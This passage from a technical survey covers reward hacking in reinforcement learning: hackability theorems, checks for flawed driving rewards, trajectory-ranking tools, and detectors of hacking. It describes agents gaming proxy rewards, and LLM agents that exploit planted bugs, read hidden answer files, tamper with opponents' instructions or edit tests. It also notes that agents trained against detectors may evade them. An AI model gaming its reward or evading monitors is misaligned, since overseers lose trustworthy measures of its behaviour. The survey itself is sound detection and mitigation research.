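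Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can safely leave out, even in this small world, so the designer has to compare every pair of policies. Each policy is a set of rooms, and ten rooms give 1,024 policies and about 524,000 pairs. A computer can check that many easily, but most environments have far too many policies to compare this way.

### Why different weights conflict

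A policy's return is the dot product of the weights w and its feature counts, so changing the counts by d changes the return by w·d. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2) and the proxy weights are (2, 1). An agent that gains one unit of the first feature and loses one of the second changes its counts by (1, −1). Its proxy return changes by 2 − 1 = 1 and its true return by 1 − 2 = −1.

One can find such a change by scaling both weight vectors to length 1 and subtracting the true one from the proxy one. If the angle between them is θ, moving the feature counts by this difference raises the scaled proxy return by 1 − cos θ and lowers the scaled true return by the same amount. This method fails only when θ is zero, meaning that one vector is a positive multiple of the other. Any other error in the weights creates a conflict, provided that the agent can vary its feature counts freely.

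In the eight cleaning policies, the robot either always cleans a room or never does, but a robot that can choose at random has more options. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 under both the true values (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0). Cleaning the attic and kitchen on 90 percent of days, and nothing on the others, earns an average of 1.8 under the true values but 0.9 under the proxy. These two rewards, which were unhackable for the eight fixed policies, therefore become hackable once the robot can randomise.

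Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their Theorem 1 covers any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract overstates this by mentioning only the case where one reward is constant. A reward never conflicts with its double, or with a version of itself that adds potential-based shaping, and none of these has to be constant.

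The proof relies on the return being linear in the occupancy measure, which means that all the points with a given return form a flat surface in the space of occupancy measures. If the surfaces of two rewards cross at some policy in the region, a small change to that policy can raise one return and lower the other. The rewards can avoid this conflict only if their surfaces coincide, in which case they rank all policies either the same way or in exactly opposite orders. Opposite orders also conflict, so the rewards must rank all policies the same way.

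Leaving out bad policies doesn't avoid the theorem, which still applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The theorem applies in both cases because each set contains such a region.

### Finite sets of policies and simplifications

The theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a small environment. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that every reward has another reward that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the reward into its opposite and stops when a strict preference first becomes a tie. For example, if the room values start at (1, 1, 1) and the kitchen's value is lowered to 0, cleaning the kitchen ties with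 doing nothing, and (1, 1, 0) is unhackable with respect to the original. At −0.1, doing nothing has a higher return than cleaning the kitchen, which reverses their order under the original reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that Theorem 2 omits a condition it needs. The policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. The simplest set that fails this condition has two policies. Any nontrivial reward ranks one above the other, so a second such reward gives either the same order or the reverse. Most sets of policies meet the condition, so the correction is minor.

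Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation called simplification. A simplification may turn strict preferences into ties, but it can't reverse a preference or break a tie. Counting rooms is a simplification of the values (1, 1.5, 2). The proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification of (1, 1, 1), even though the pair is unhackable, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when their true values are equal.

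Whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification depends on how many ties it contains between policies. Each tie restricts the possible weights, and if the ties allow only rescalings of the original reward, it has no non-trivial simplification. A reward with no ties over a finite set of policies has a non-trivial simplification unless the policies' occupancy measures lie on one line.

Even when a simplification exists, the designer can't choose its ties one by one. Suppose the designer doesn't care about the attic as long as the robot cleans the other rooms. Making "all three rooms" tie with "bedroom and kitchen" requires an attic value of 0, so cleaning the attic also adds no reward when the other rooms are dirty. In an example with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of the policies could come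 from any reward. If three of the policies tied, the fourth had to tie as well.

### How much a possible conflict matters

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some improvement in the proxy return could lower the true return. Hackability doesn't measure how large the loss would be or how likely training is to cause it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "strict, arguably too strict", and that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a pair is hackable.

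The definition of hackability treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return therefore makes the pair hackable, even if no agent would ever find that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely. They are more concerned about simple behaviours with low proxy return and high true return, because an agent could learn one early, appear trustworthy, and then abandon it as training continues.

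Training on a hackable proxy can be harmless. The room-counting proxy is hackable when the rooms are worth (1, 1.5, 3), but if there is no penalty for cleaning, the best policy under both the proxy and the true values is to clean the whole house. The conflict matters if the robot has time for only the kitchen or the other two rooms. It would then choose the other two and earn 2.5 instead of 3.

Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring conflicts where the true returns differ by less than some tolerance, or weighting conflicts by how likely an agent is to encounter them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the first idea to errors in a model of the environment, counting a reversal only if both differences in return exceed the tolerance. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, as described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), covers only proxies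 that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this definition, the room-counting proxy is not hackable when cleaning carries no penalty.

The strict definition is still a reasonable starting point, because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through or where it will stop. But almost any error in the weights makes a reward hackable, so a designer learns little from finding out that a proxy is hackable. It is more useful to look for severe conflicts between the proxy and the true reward that an agent could plausibly reach.

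### Driving rewards that favour crashing

Knox and colleagues looked for such conflicts in published rewards for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers from respected conferences and journals and examined 10 of them in detail, usually with the help of the papers' authors. They used eight checks:

| Check | Question for the designer | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage particular ways of driving, without a guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
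| Order of preference | Does the reward rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often could the car crash before staying parked scored higher? | All 9 rewards tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Learnable loopholes | Does the reward encourage a bad habit seen in trained agents? | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
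| Missing attributes | Does the reward ignore an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count one outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did someone tune the reward to make agents perform better? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

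A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The designer can do every check on paper except the one for loopholes, which needs a trained agent.

The shaping rewards encouraged habits such as staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the 10 papers examined in detail, 8 used shaping. None of them identified which part of the reward was shaping and which was the actual goal, or discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe.

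For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine of the rewards. Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked, but under seven of the nine, the car that crashed had the higher return, because it gained more reward over the first half of the trip than it lost in the crash.

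The remaining two rewards failed the third check, which asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, with a halfway crash otherwise. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

return of parking = p × return of success + (1 − p) × return of crash

Knox and colleagues solved this for p and converted the result into kilometres per collision. They compared these distances with a rough estimate for 16- and 17-year-old American drivers who are legally drunk. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers.

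One of the nine rewards behind these figures was for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Knox and colleagues also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Under a lenient reward, driving dangerously earns at least as much as staying parked, but the trained car didn't necessarily crash this often, since an agent can earn even more by driving well.

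A designer might keep the collision penalty small to help the agent learn, since an agent crashes often early in training and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest instead starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The second option leaves the final reward correct, but the designer has to judge the agent by that final reward throughout training.

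### Ranking trajectories, step by step

A designer can apply the same approach to any reward:

1. Write down a varied set of trajectories. Include success, doing nothing, failing partway, repeating a rewarded event, and pushing each rewarded feature to an extreme.
2. Rank them by judgement, before calculating any returns.
3. Calculate the feature totals and return of each trajectory, using the discount factor and episode length planned for training.
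4. Examine every pair that the reward ranks the wrong way round. If other weights would fix the order without breaking another pair, change the weights. If no weights would, add a feature.
5. For each serious failure, calculate how often it could happen before doing nothing scored higher.
6. Repeat the check with new trajectories.

In this invented example, the trip is 10 kilometres long and the reward is 1 per kilometre, minus 4 for a collision, with no discounting. The last column gives the returns for a revised reward.

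| Trajectory | Person's rank | First return | Revised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Stays parked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the passenger halfway | 3 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Crashes halfway | 4 | 1 | −450,000.5 |

The first reward gets two of the six pairs wrong because it ranks both halfway trips above staying parked. Raising the collision penalty to 6 gives the crash a return of −1, which is below parking. But the car would still break even if only 1 in 11 trips succeeded, since one safe trip earns 10 and ten crashes lose 10. Each kilometre earns 1 and each collision subtracts 6, so a car that collides once every 6 kilometres breaks even. If the designer wants at least 500,000 kilometres per collision, the penalty has to be 500,000.

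Changing the collision penalty cannot fix the other pair. Leaving the passenger halfway covers 5 kilometres with no collisions, so it ranks below parking only if the weight on distance is negative. But a negative weight would also rank a safe arrival below parking. The reward is missing a feature for reaching the destination.

Knox and colleagues give a related example with two taxi services. One always stops halfway to the destination, and the other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover half the distance on average, so they would earn the same average reward if it measured only progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

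The revised reward gives 10 for arriving and subtracts 0.1 per kilometre for running costs. A safe 10-kilometre trip therefore earns 9, or 0.9 per kilometre, so limiting collisions to one per 500,000 kilometres requires a collision penalty of about 450,000. To speed up learning, the designer could add a potential based on the remaining distance, as long as the potential is zero wherever the episode ends. Otherwise the reward would repeat the earlier mistake by letting the car keep 5 points of shaping reward for abandoning its passenger halfway.

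Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every feature in money, so that the weights come from estimates of what people would pay for each outcome. In 2020, American regulators valued small reductions in the risk of death at the equivalent of $11.6 million per life. That figure gives the designer a defensible starting point for the collision penalty, though a passenger's fear or discomfort is harder to price.

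Ranking trajectories can expose a bad trade-off only if someone writes down a trajectory that contains it. The CoastRunners score would have passed a check against fast laps, slow laps and crashes, unless someone had thought to include a boat that circled and hit the same targets repeatedly.

### Scoring the agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

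coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. The first driving reward above scores (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, and the revised one scores 1.

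The coefficient also applies to random outcomes. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a car that succeeds on 90 percent of trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably rank it below. One of the six pairs among these four options would then be in the wrong order, giving a coefficient of 0.67.

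Because of that one error, the reward favors a car that crashes on every tenth trip, yet the error counts no more than a mistake about two almost equally good routes. A designer should therefore examine the wrongly ranked pairs as well as the score.

Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient in tasks without a fixed end, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty grid that Booth and colleagues used, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A harder task with more features may need more trajectories.

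Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. Participants saw 12 ranked trajectories from Hungry Thirsty and repeatedly chose between two rewards. With only the rewards and the rankings, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95 percent when a chart of the rankings was added. Participants also reported less mental effort.

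The test conditions favoured the coefficient. The rankings came from the task's true measure of success, so the imaginary expert never made a mistake, and the participants chose between existing rewards instead of writing their own. The participants also chose faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

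### Comparing rewards and choosing weights without training

Other tools compare two rewards directly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC, which removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards and then measures how closely the results correlate. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant or potential-based shaping doesn't change the EPIC distance. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this distance gives an upper limit on how much the resulting policies can differ in performance. A later measure, DARD, also accounts for how the environment behaves, and the STARC family of measures gives a lower limit as well.

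These distances need a reference reward that the designer already trusts, which rules them out for most new tasks. They are useful for replacing a trusted reward with one that takes fewer resources to evaluate, or for checking whether a rewritten program computes an equivalent reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use rankings to set the reward's weights in the first place. In their method, EARS, language models propose a small set of features and a plausible range for each feature's total over an episode. EARS then creates artificial trajectories by picking totals at random from those ranges. A person or a language model chooses between two of these trajectories at a time, and EARS finds weights that fit the choices.

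Each answer narrows the possible weights. Suppose the reward is 1 per kilometre minus c per collision. If someone would rather leave the car parked than drive 1,000 kilometres with one collision, c is above 1,000. If they would also accept one collision in a million kilometres, c is below a million. EARS then selects a pair for which the remaining weights imply strongly conflicting preferences, such as parking against one collision in 100,000 kilometres. It uses only pairs that differ in at most two features, which should make the questions easier to answer.

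Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving. Its rewards agreed with the true reward better than those a language model wrote directly, and matched or beat rewards learned from comparisons of real trajectories. When the language model was given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the rewards it wrote were often no better than those it wrote with no description. A designer who asks a language model for a reward should therefore check how that reward ranks trajectories.

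Many of the invented trajectories may be physically impossible, but preferences between them still carry information about the weights. A more serious limitation is that the answers in these tests came from the true reward or from a language model. People may find it much harder to give consistent answers about totals such as "40 patients in critical condition and 90 days of strict lockdown" than about a drive they can watch.

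## Detecting reward hacking during and after training

Checks before training can miss exploits that nobody imagined, so a designer also has to look for hacking once an agent starts learning. Controlled work on detecting it began with experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. These drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent sees the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. One road has an on-ramp, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The epidemic simulation uses population data from Austin, Texas. Social-distancing rules have five levels, and each day the agent raises, lowers or keeps the current level.

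The glucose agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it chooses a dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy reward and then scored them on a true reward. They could do this because they wrote both rewards. They mainly varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

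| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
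| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the four abrupt cases, the proxy reward rose rapidly and the true reward dropped once the networks passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. Each point on their plots is a separately trained agent, so the jump is a difference between a smaller agent and a larger one. Someone who trained only the larger agent might just see the proxy reward rise and level off. Testing small agents first to save money would not have revealed the problem, because the small agents behaved well.

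The researchers also tried three ways to make agents more capable besides changing network size, each in one simulation. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards but later lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Extra testing had the same effect in the epidemic simulation. In both the traffic and epidemic experiments, a plot of the proxy reward would not have revealed the drop in true reward.

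### What the larger agents did

The clearest case is the highway merge described earlier, where only the larger networks stopped their car on the ramp to raise the average speed. To see why stopping can raise the average, suppose 19 cars are driving at 20 metres per second and one is on the ramp. If it merges and everyone slows to 18, the average is 18. If it stops, the other 19 cars keep going at 20 and the average is 19. In this example, stopping gives the higher average whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than 1 metre per second.

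Stopping a car isn't obviously harder than merging, so it would have been difficult to predict that only the larger networks would stop the car. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from the trend in smaller agents does not catch every case of hacking.

In the epidemic simulation, the proxy reward counted public health and the economy but left out politics. The larger network tightened the rules much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions when people could see few signs of infection. A public-health official might reasonably prefer the larger network's policy, so it counts as reward hacking only if one accepts the researchers' true reward.

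The glucose result also depends on whose interests count. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient without much money. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents more than one visit per 4,200 units or so. The larger networks' treatment prevented fewer visits than that and cost more overall, though a richer patient would probably choose it anyway.

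The table leaves out a hack in Riverraid. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the two rewards rose together. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, which let them survive without shooting or moving forward. The table records whether the true reward fell as networks grew. By that test the proxy was harmless, but it would have been a problem for a designer who had trained one of the stationary agents.

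### Why a positive correlation is little comfort

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy correlates strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 episodes of the same agent, once very early in training and once at its highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but usually still high, even in cases where training had reduced the true reward. Of the settings they tested, only the merge with average speed had a negative correlation.

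The correlation compares episodes of one policy, whereas hacking is a change from one policy to another. In the epidemic simulation, a severe outbreak probably lowers both the proxy and true rewards whatever the agent does, and that alone would make them correlate. The correlation does not measure how the true reward changes when a new policy starts imposing restrictions weeks earlier.

The correlation is still somewhat informative, since the pairs with very high correlations showed no hacking and those with negative correlations showed the most. A designer who can measure the true reward in 30 episodes should treat a negative correlation as a serious warning, but shouldn't take a moderately positive one as a sign of safety.

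### Comparing an agent with a reference policy

In many applications the true reward is rarely or never available. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed Polynomaly, a task in which a detector must distinguish acceptable policies from problematic ones without access to the true reward. The detector is given a reference policy that people have checked and found acceptable, but not the best possible. The reference policy was always a small or medium-sized network, because those tended to perform reasonably without reward hacking.

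Their detectors measure how differently the two policies act:

1. Run the unknown policy for several episodes, 5 in traffic and 32 in the epidemic.
2. At regular intervals, take the state it is in and look up the probability it gives to each action. Call these probabilities P.
3. Look up the probabilities that the reference policy would give in the same state. Call these Q.
4. Calculate a distance between P and Q.
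5. Combine the distances from all the episodes into one score. A high score suggests hacking.

One distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If M is the average of P and Q, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where p, q and m are the probabilities of one action and the sums run over all actions. The other is the Hellinger distance, which the researchers define as

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

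Suppose that in some state of the epidemic, the reference policy raises restrictions with probability 0.1, lowers them with probability 0.1 and keeps them unchanged with probability 0.8, while the unknown policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.31 and the Hellinger distance is 0.33. Both are 0 for identical policies, and their maximums are 0.69 and 1, respectively.

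The final score can be the mean of the distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest). If the policies differ by 0.33 on ten steps of a 200-step episode and agree on the rest, the mean is only 0.017, but the range is 0.33. If the distance is the same at every step, the range is 0, however large the distance is.

Pan and colleagues report each detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent.

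| Flawed reward | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only nearby | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

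No detector works in every case. On the epidemic task, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence does slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distances does well. This may be because the larger networks differed from the reference mainly in when they tightened the rules, which would produce a few large distances and many small ones. The mean distances also nearly fail on the merge task with the average-speed reward, even though a stopped car is an obvious change in behavior. The detector there relies on what the reference policy would do with a car stopped on the ramp. That policy may rarely have encountered this situation, so its output may not be a useful baseline.

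The sets are also very small. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, the misweighted merge has 21 pairs to compare, and an AUROC of 81.0 percent means the detector put 17 of them in the right order. Each acceptable policy appears in 7 pairs, so one unusual policy can move the figure by up to 33 percentage points. One author labelled all the policies by their true reward relative to the others, and the researchers dropped those that seemed ambiguous. Dropping them makes the detector's task easier than it would be in practice, where a designer can't exclude unclear cases.

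A second measure, the F-1 score, makes the results look better than they are. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of problematic policies that set off an alarm. On the misweighted merge, all three detectors have a best F-1 score of 0.824. But flagging every policy in that set gives the same score, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.7. On two of the other sets, the range of Hellinger distances also does no better than flagging everything.

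Even a much better detector of this kind would have a basic limitation, because it measures how much a policy differs from the reference, not whether the policy is harmful. It could therefore flag a policy that drives better than the reference. Pan and colleagues offer their detectors as baselines for others to improve on, and the results support no stronger claim.

### A study of 15,247 episodes

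In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The environments were five Atari games, four simulated walking and running robots, three navigation grids, and three environments built to provoke hacking.

They ran six detectors together:

| Detector | What sets it off |
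|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The ratio of proxy reward to true reward moves away from its normal value |
| Proxy optimisation | The correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5 |
| Reward tampering | The rewards have an unusual mean, spread, trend or number of sudden changes |
| Objective misalignment | The agent takes its actions in an unusual order |
| Exploitation patterns | The score is far outside the usual range |
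| Wireheading | A program touches the code that computes the reward |

The first two detectors need the true reward at every stage of training, and a designer who had it could train on it directly, or at least plot it. These two also matter most. When Shihab and colleagues removed one detector at a time, removing either of these lowered the F1 score from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing any one of the other four left it at 0.787 or higher. They don't report a score with both removed, though most designers would have to use that version.

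To check the detectors, three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and agreed closely with each other. Each of the other 13,091 counted as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that judging the detectors by those labels would be circular, and report precision and recall only for the expert-labelled episodes. The accuracy claims are therefore based on about one seventh of the headline total of 15,247 episodes.

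On the expert-labelled episodes, precision was 78.4 percent and recall 81.7 percent, and the experts found hacking in 21.3 percent. Approximate counts follow from these percentages:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 375 | 84 | 459 |
| No hacking | 103 | 1,594 | 1,697 |

The detectors missed 84 cases of hacking and raised false alarms on about 6 percent of the normal episodes. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common hacking is. If only 2 percent of episodes involved hacking and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 episodes would produce about 163 correct alarms and 600 false ones, so roughly four in five alarms would be wrong. The researchers say that a stricter threshold could raise precision to 85–90 percent on their data, but recall would fall to 65–70 percent.

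The case reports from games and robots could not show how often reward hacking happens, and the 21.3 percent figure is a poor estimate of it. Some of the environments were designed to provoke hacking, and the result depends heavily on what the researchers took the true objective to be. Five experts and practitioners settled the true objective through repeated rounds of rating. For the simulated robots, it was energy efficiency. An agent that ran as fast as it could might therefore count as hacking, even though the usual reward for these tasks encourages speed.

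Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten repetitions make 750 training runs, so 15,247 episodes is about 20 per run. (Some combinations are probably impossible, since two of the algorithms normally choose from a fixed list of actions and the simulated robots need continuous ones, but half as many runs would still leave only about 40 episodes each.) Yet Shihab and colleagues report that hacking typically emerged between episodes 200 and 800, and that their detectors flagged it within 12.3 episodes on average. They may have kept only a sample of each run, but a delay of 12 episodes is difficult to measure when so few episodes are sampled. They also give the combined detector's area under the curve as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another.

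Rare kinds of hacking get very little testing. Three categories make up about 90 percent of the cases the experts found, which leaves fewer than 50 episodes for tampering, exploitation and wireheading combined. The 81.2 percent precision for wireheading must therefore be based on few examples.

The most useful finding, if it holds up, may be that hacking emerged gradually in 67 percent of cases, suddenly in 24 percent and off and on in 9 percent. An alarm that reacts only to sudden changes would miss most of these cases. The figures come from the 2025 version of the paper, which the same researchers revised in January 2026 and renamed *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

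### Planting the exploit

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with these labels by planting an exploit themselves and making its use visible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* did this in 2017 with the tomatoes that only looked watered. Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to language models, which differ from the agents in most of this work but raise the same measurement problem.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a small simulated file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, an agent could find the answer in a hidden file, exploit a bug in the rules, read its opponent's instructions or secretly add to them. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug let the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one. The program records every use of a planted exploit, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour afterwards.

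Across 12 language models, agents used an exploit in 17.2 percent of three-game sequences. The average was 34.8 percent for bugs in the rules and 3.8 percent for tampering with the opponent's instructions. Models that rarely used one kind of exploit sometimes used another often, so testing with a single planted exploit is a poor guide to how often a model will use others. In further tests with five of the models, exploits mostly became more common as the puzzles got harder. Explicitly forbidding exploits made them less common but did not eliminate them.

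This approach measures the use of planted exploits exactly, but it doesn't detect when an agent exploits a bug the researchers didn't know about, so Roth and colleagues say the underlying game must be free of bugs. It can also count exploration as hacking, since opening a hidden file is recorded as an exploit whatever the agent's purpose. Because the models were trained before they played the games, the results don't show how hacking develops during training.

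Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied that development directly. They trained a small language model on scores from a larger one, which acted as a judge, and added a known flaw to the scores. Their system, called CHERRL, uses

proxy reward = judge's score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant property, such as praising itself or using particular words, and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the bonus acts like a badly chosen feature with that weight. The judge's score without the bonus stands in for the true reward, but imperfectly, because the judge has its own biases.

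The experiments tested four such properties on two sets of tasks, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the model probably produced the property too rarely to learn that it was rewarded. Where hacking appeared, it could undo the benefit of training. On a medical test, the untrained model scored 42.8, normal training raised this to 47.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

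Even with a planted flaw, researchers have to define when hacking begins. Wang and colleagues date it from the first training step at which both the average gap between the proxy reward and the judge's score and the share of high-scoring answers with the property reach set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478 across runs. In most runs the choice of thresholds made little difference, but in one the start varied from step 301 to step 443. The rule also doesn't require the judge's score to fall, so strictly speaking it dates the spread of the property rather than the damage.

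Hacking began sooner when the property had been more common in good answers early in training, which fits the earlier results on correlation. A property that initially accompanies success is reinforced along with it, and the agent is then more likely to learn that the property is rewarded even by itself. The evidence comes from only six runs.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a program could find where the hacking started from the training records, without seeing the judge's separate score. Their best detector, a language model that could search the records and run calculations on them, was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the run with the uncertain start. It compared early answers with late ones, then narrowed down when the change occurred. Two simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Every run contained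 hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

### What to watch

The most valuable thing to record is a measure of success that is not part of the reward. It can be crude or difficult to collect, as long as the designer can still collect it occasionally. For the CoastRunners boat, the share of races finished would have been enough. The timing of the measurement also matters. In the vacuum example, a photograph of the floor at the end of the episode would show no dust for any of the three policies that clean. Checks at random moments would show an average of 0.9 units of dust for the tidy robot, 1.3 for the one that keeps dumping a single unit, and 8.5 for the one that leaves the floor dirty until the end.

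If this measure also guides the choice of weights, the designer should hold back a second one for the final check. A separate measure may add less than expected. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), programming agents could cheat by hard-coding the answers to visible tests or by editing the test files. Hidden tests added only a little to what a language model found by reading the agents' work.

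Most agents' episodes take little effort to read or watch, and those with the highest proxy returns are the best place to start. The Q*bert agent triggered its bug in only a minority of episodes, so a viewer who picked one at random would probably have missed it. Calculating the highest return possible from intended behaviour beforehand also helps. If a vacuum robot earns 1 for each unit of dust it collects and the room holds 10 units, a return of 11 proves that something is wrong. The sample should also include a few ordinary episodes, because an agent that always uses its exploit may have no unusually high scores.

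Finally, the designer should plot every feature separately, since totals and averages can hide large changes that cancel out. In the highway merge, the average speed looked better than before, but the lowest speed of any car and the number of cars leaving the ramp would both have dropped to zero. A sudden jump in one feature is worth investigating even if the return barely changes. It may reflect real progress, such as a robot arm that has just learned to stack bricks.

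To detect gradual changes, the designer needs to compare the agent with a much earlier version as well as the most recent one. The designer also needs to repeat the comparison after any increase in network size, training time or precision of control, because Pan and colleagues found that such increases can make a harmless agent harmful under the same reward.

An alarm from any of these checks is a reason to inspect the agent's behaviour and repair the reward. Penalising the agent for alarms during training is riskier. Pan and colleagues suggest training against a detector as one possible remedy, but point out that the agent would then be optimising against it. A detector that worked well on agents trained without it could fail on agents penalised for setting it off.

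## Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy

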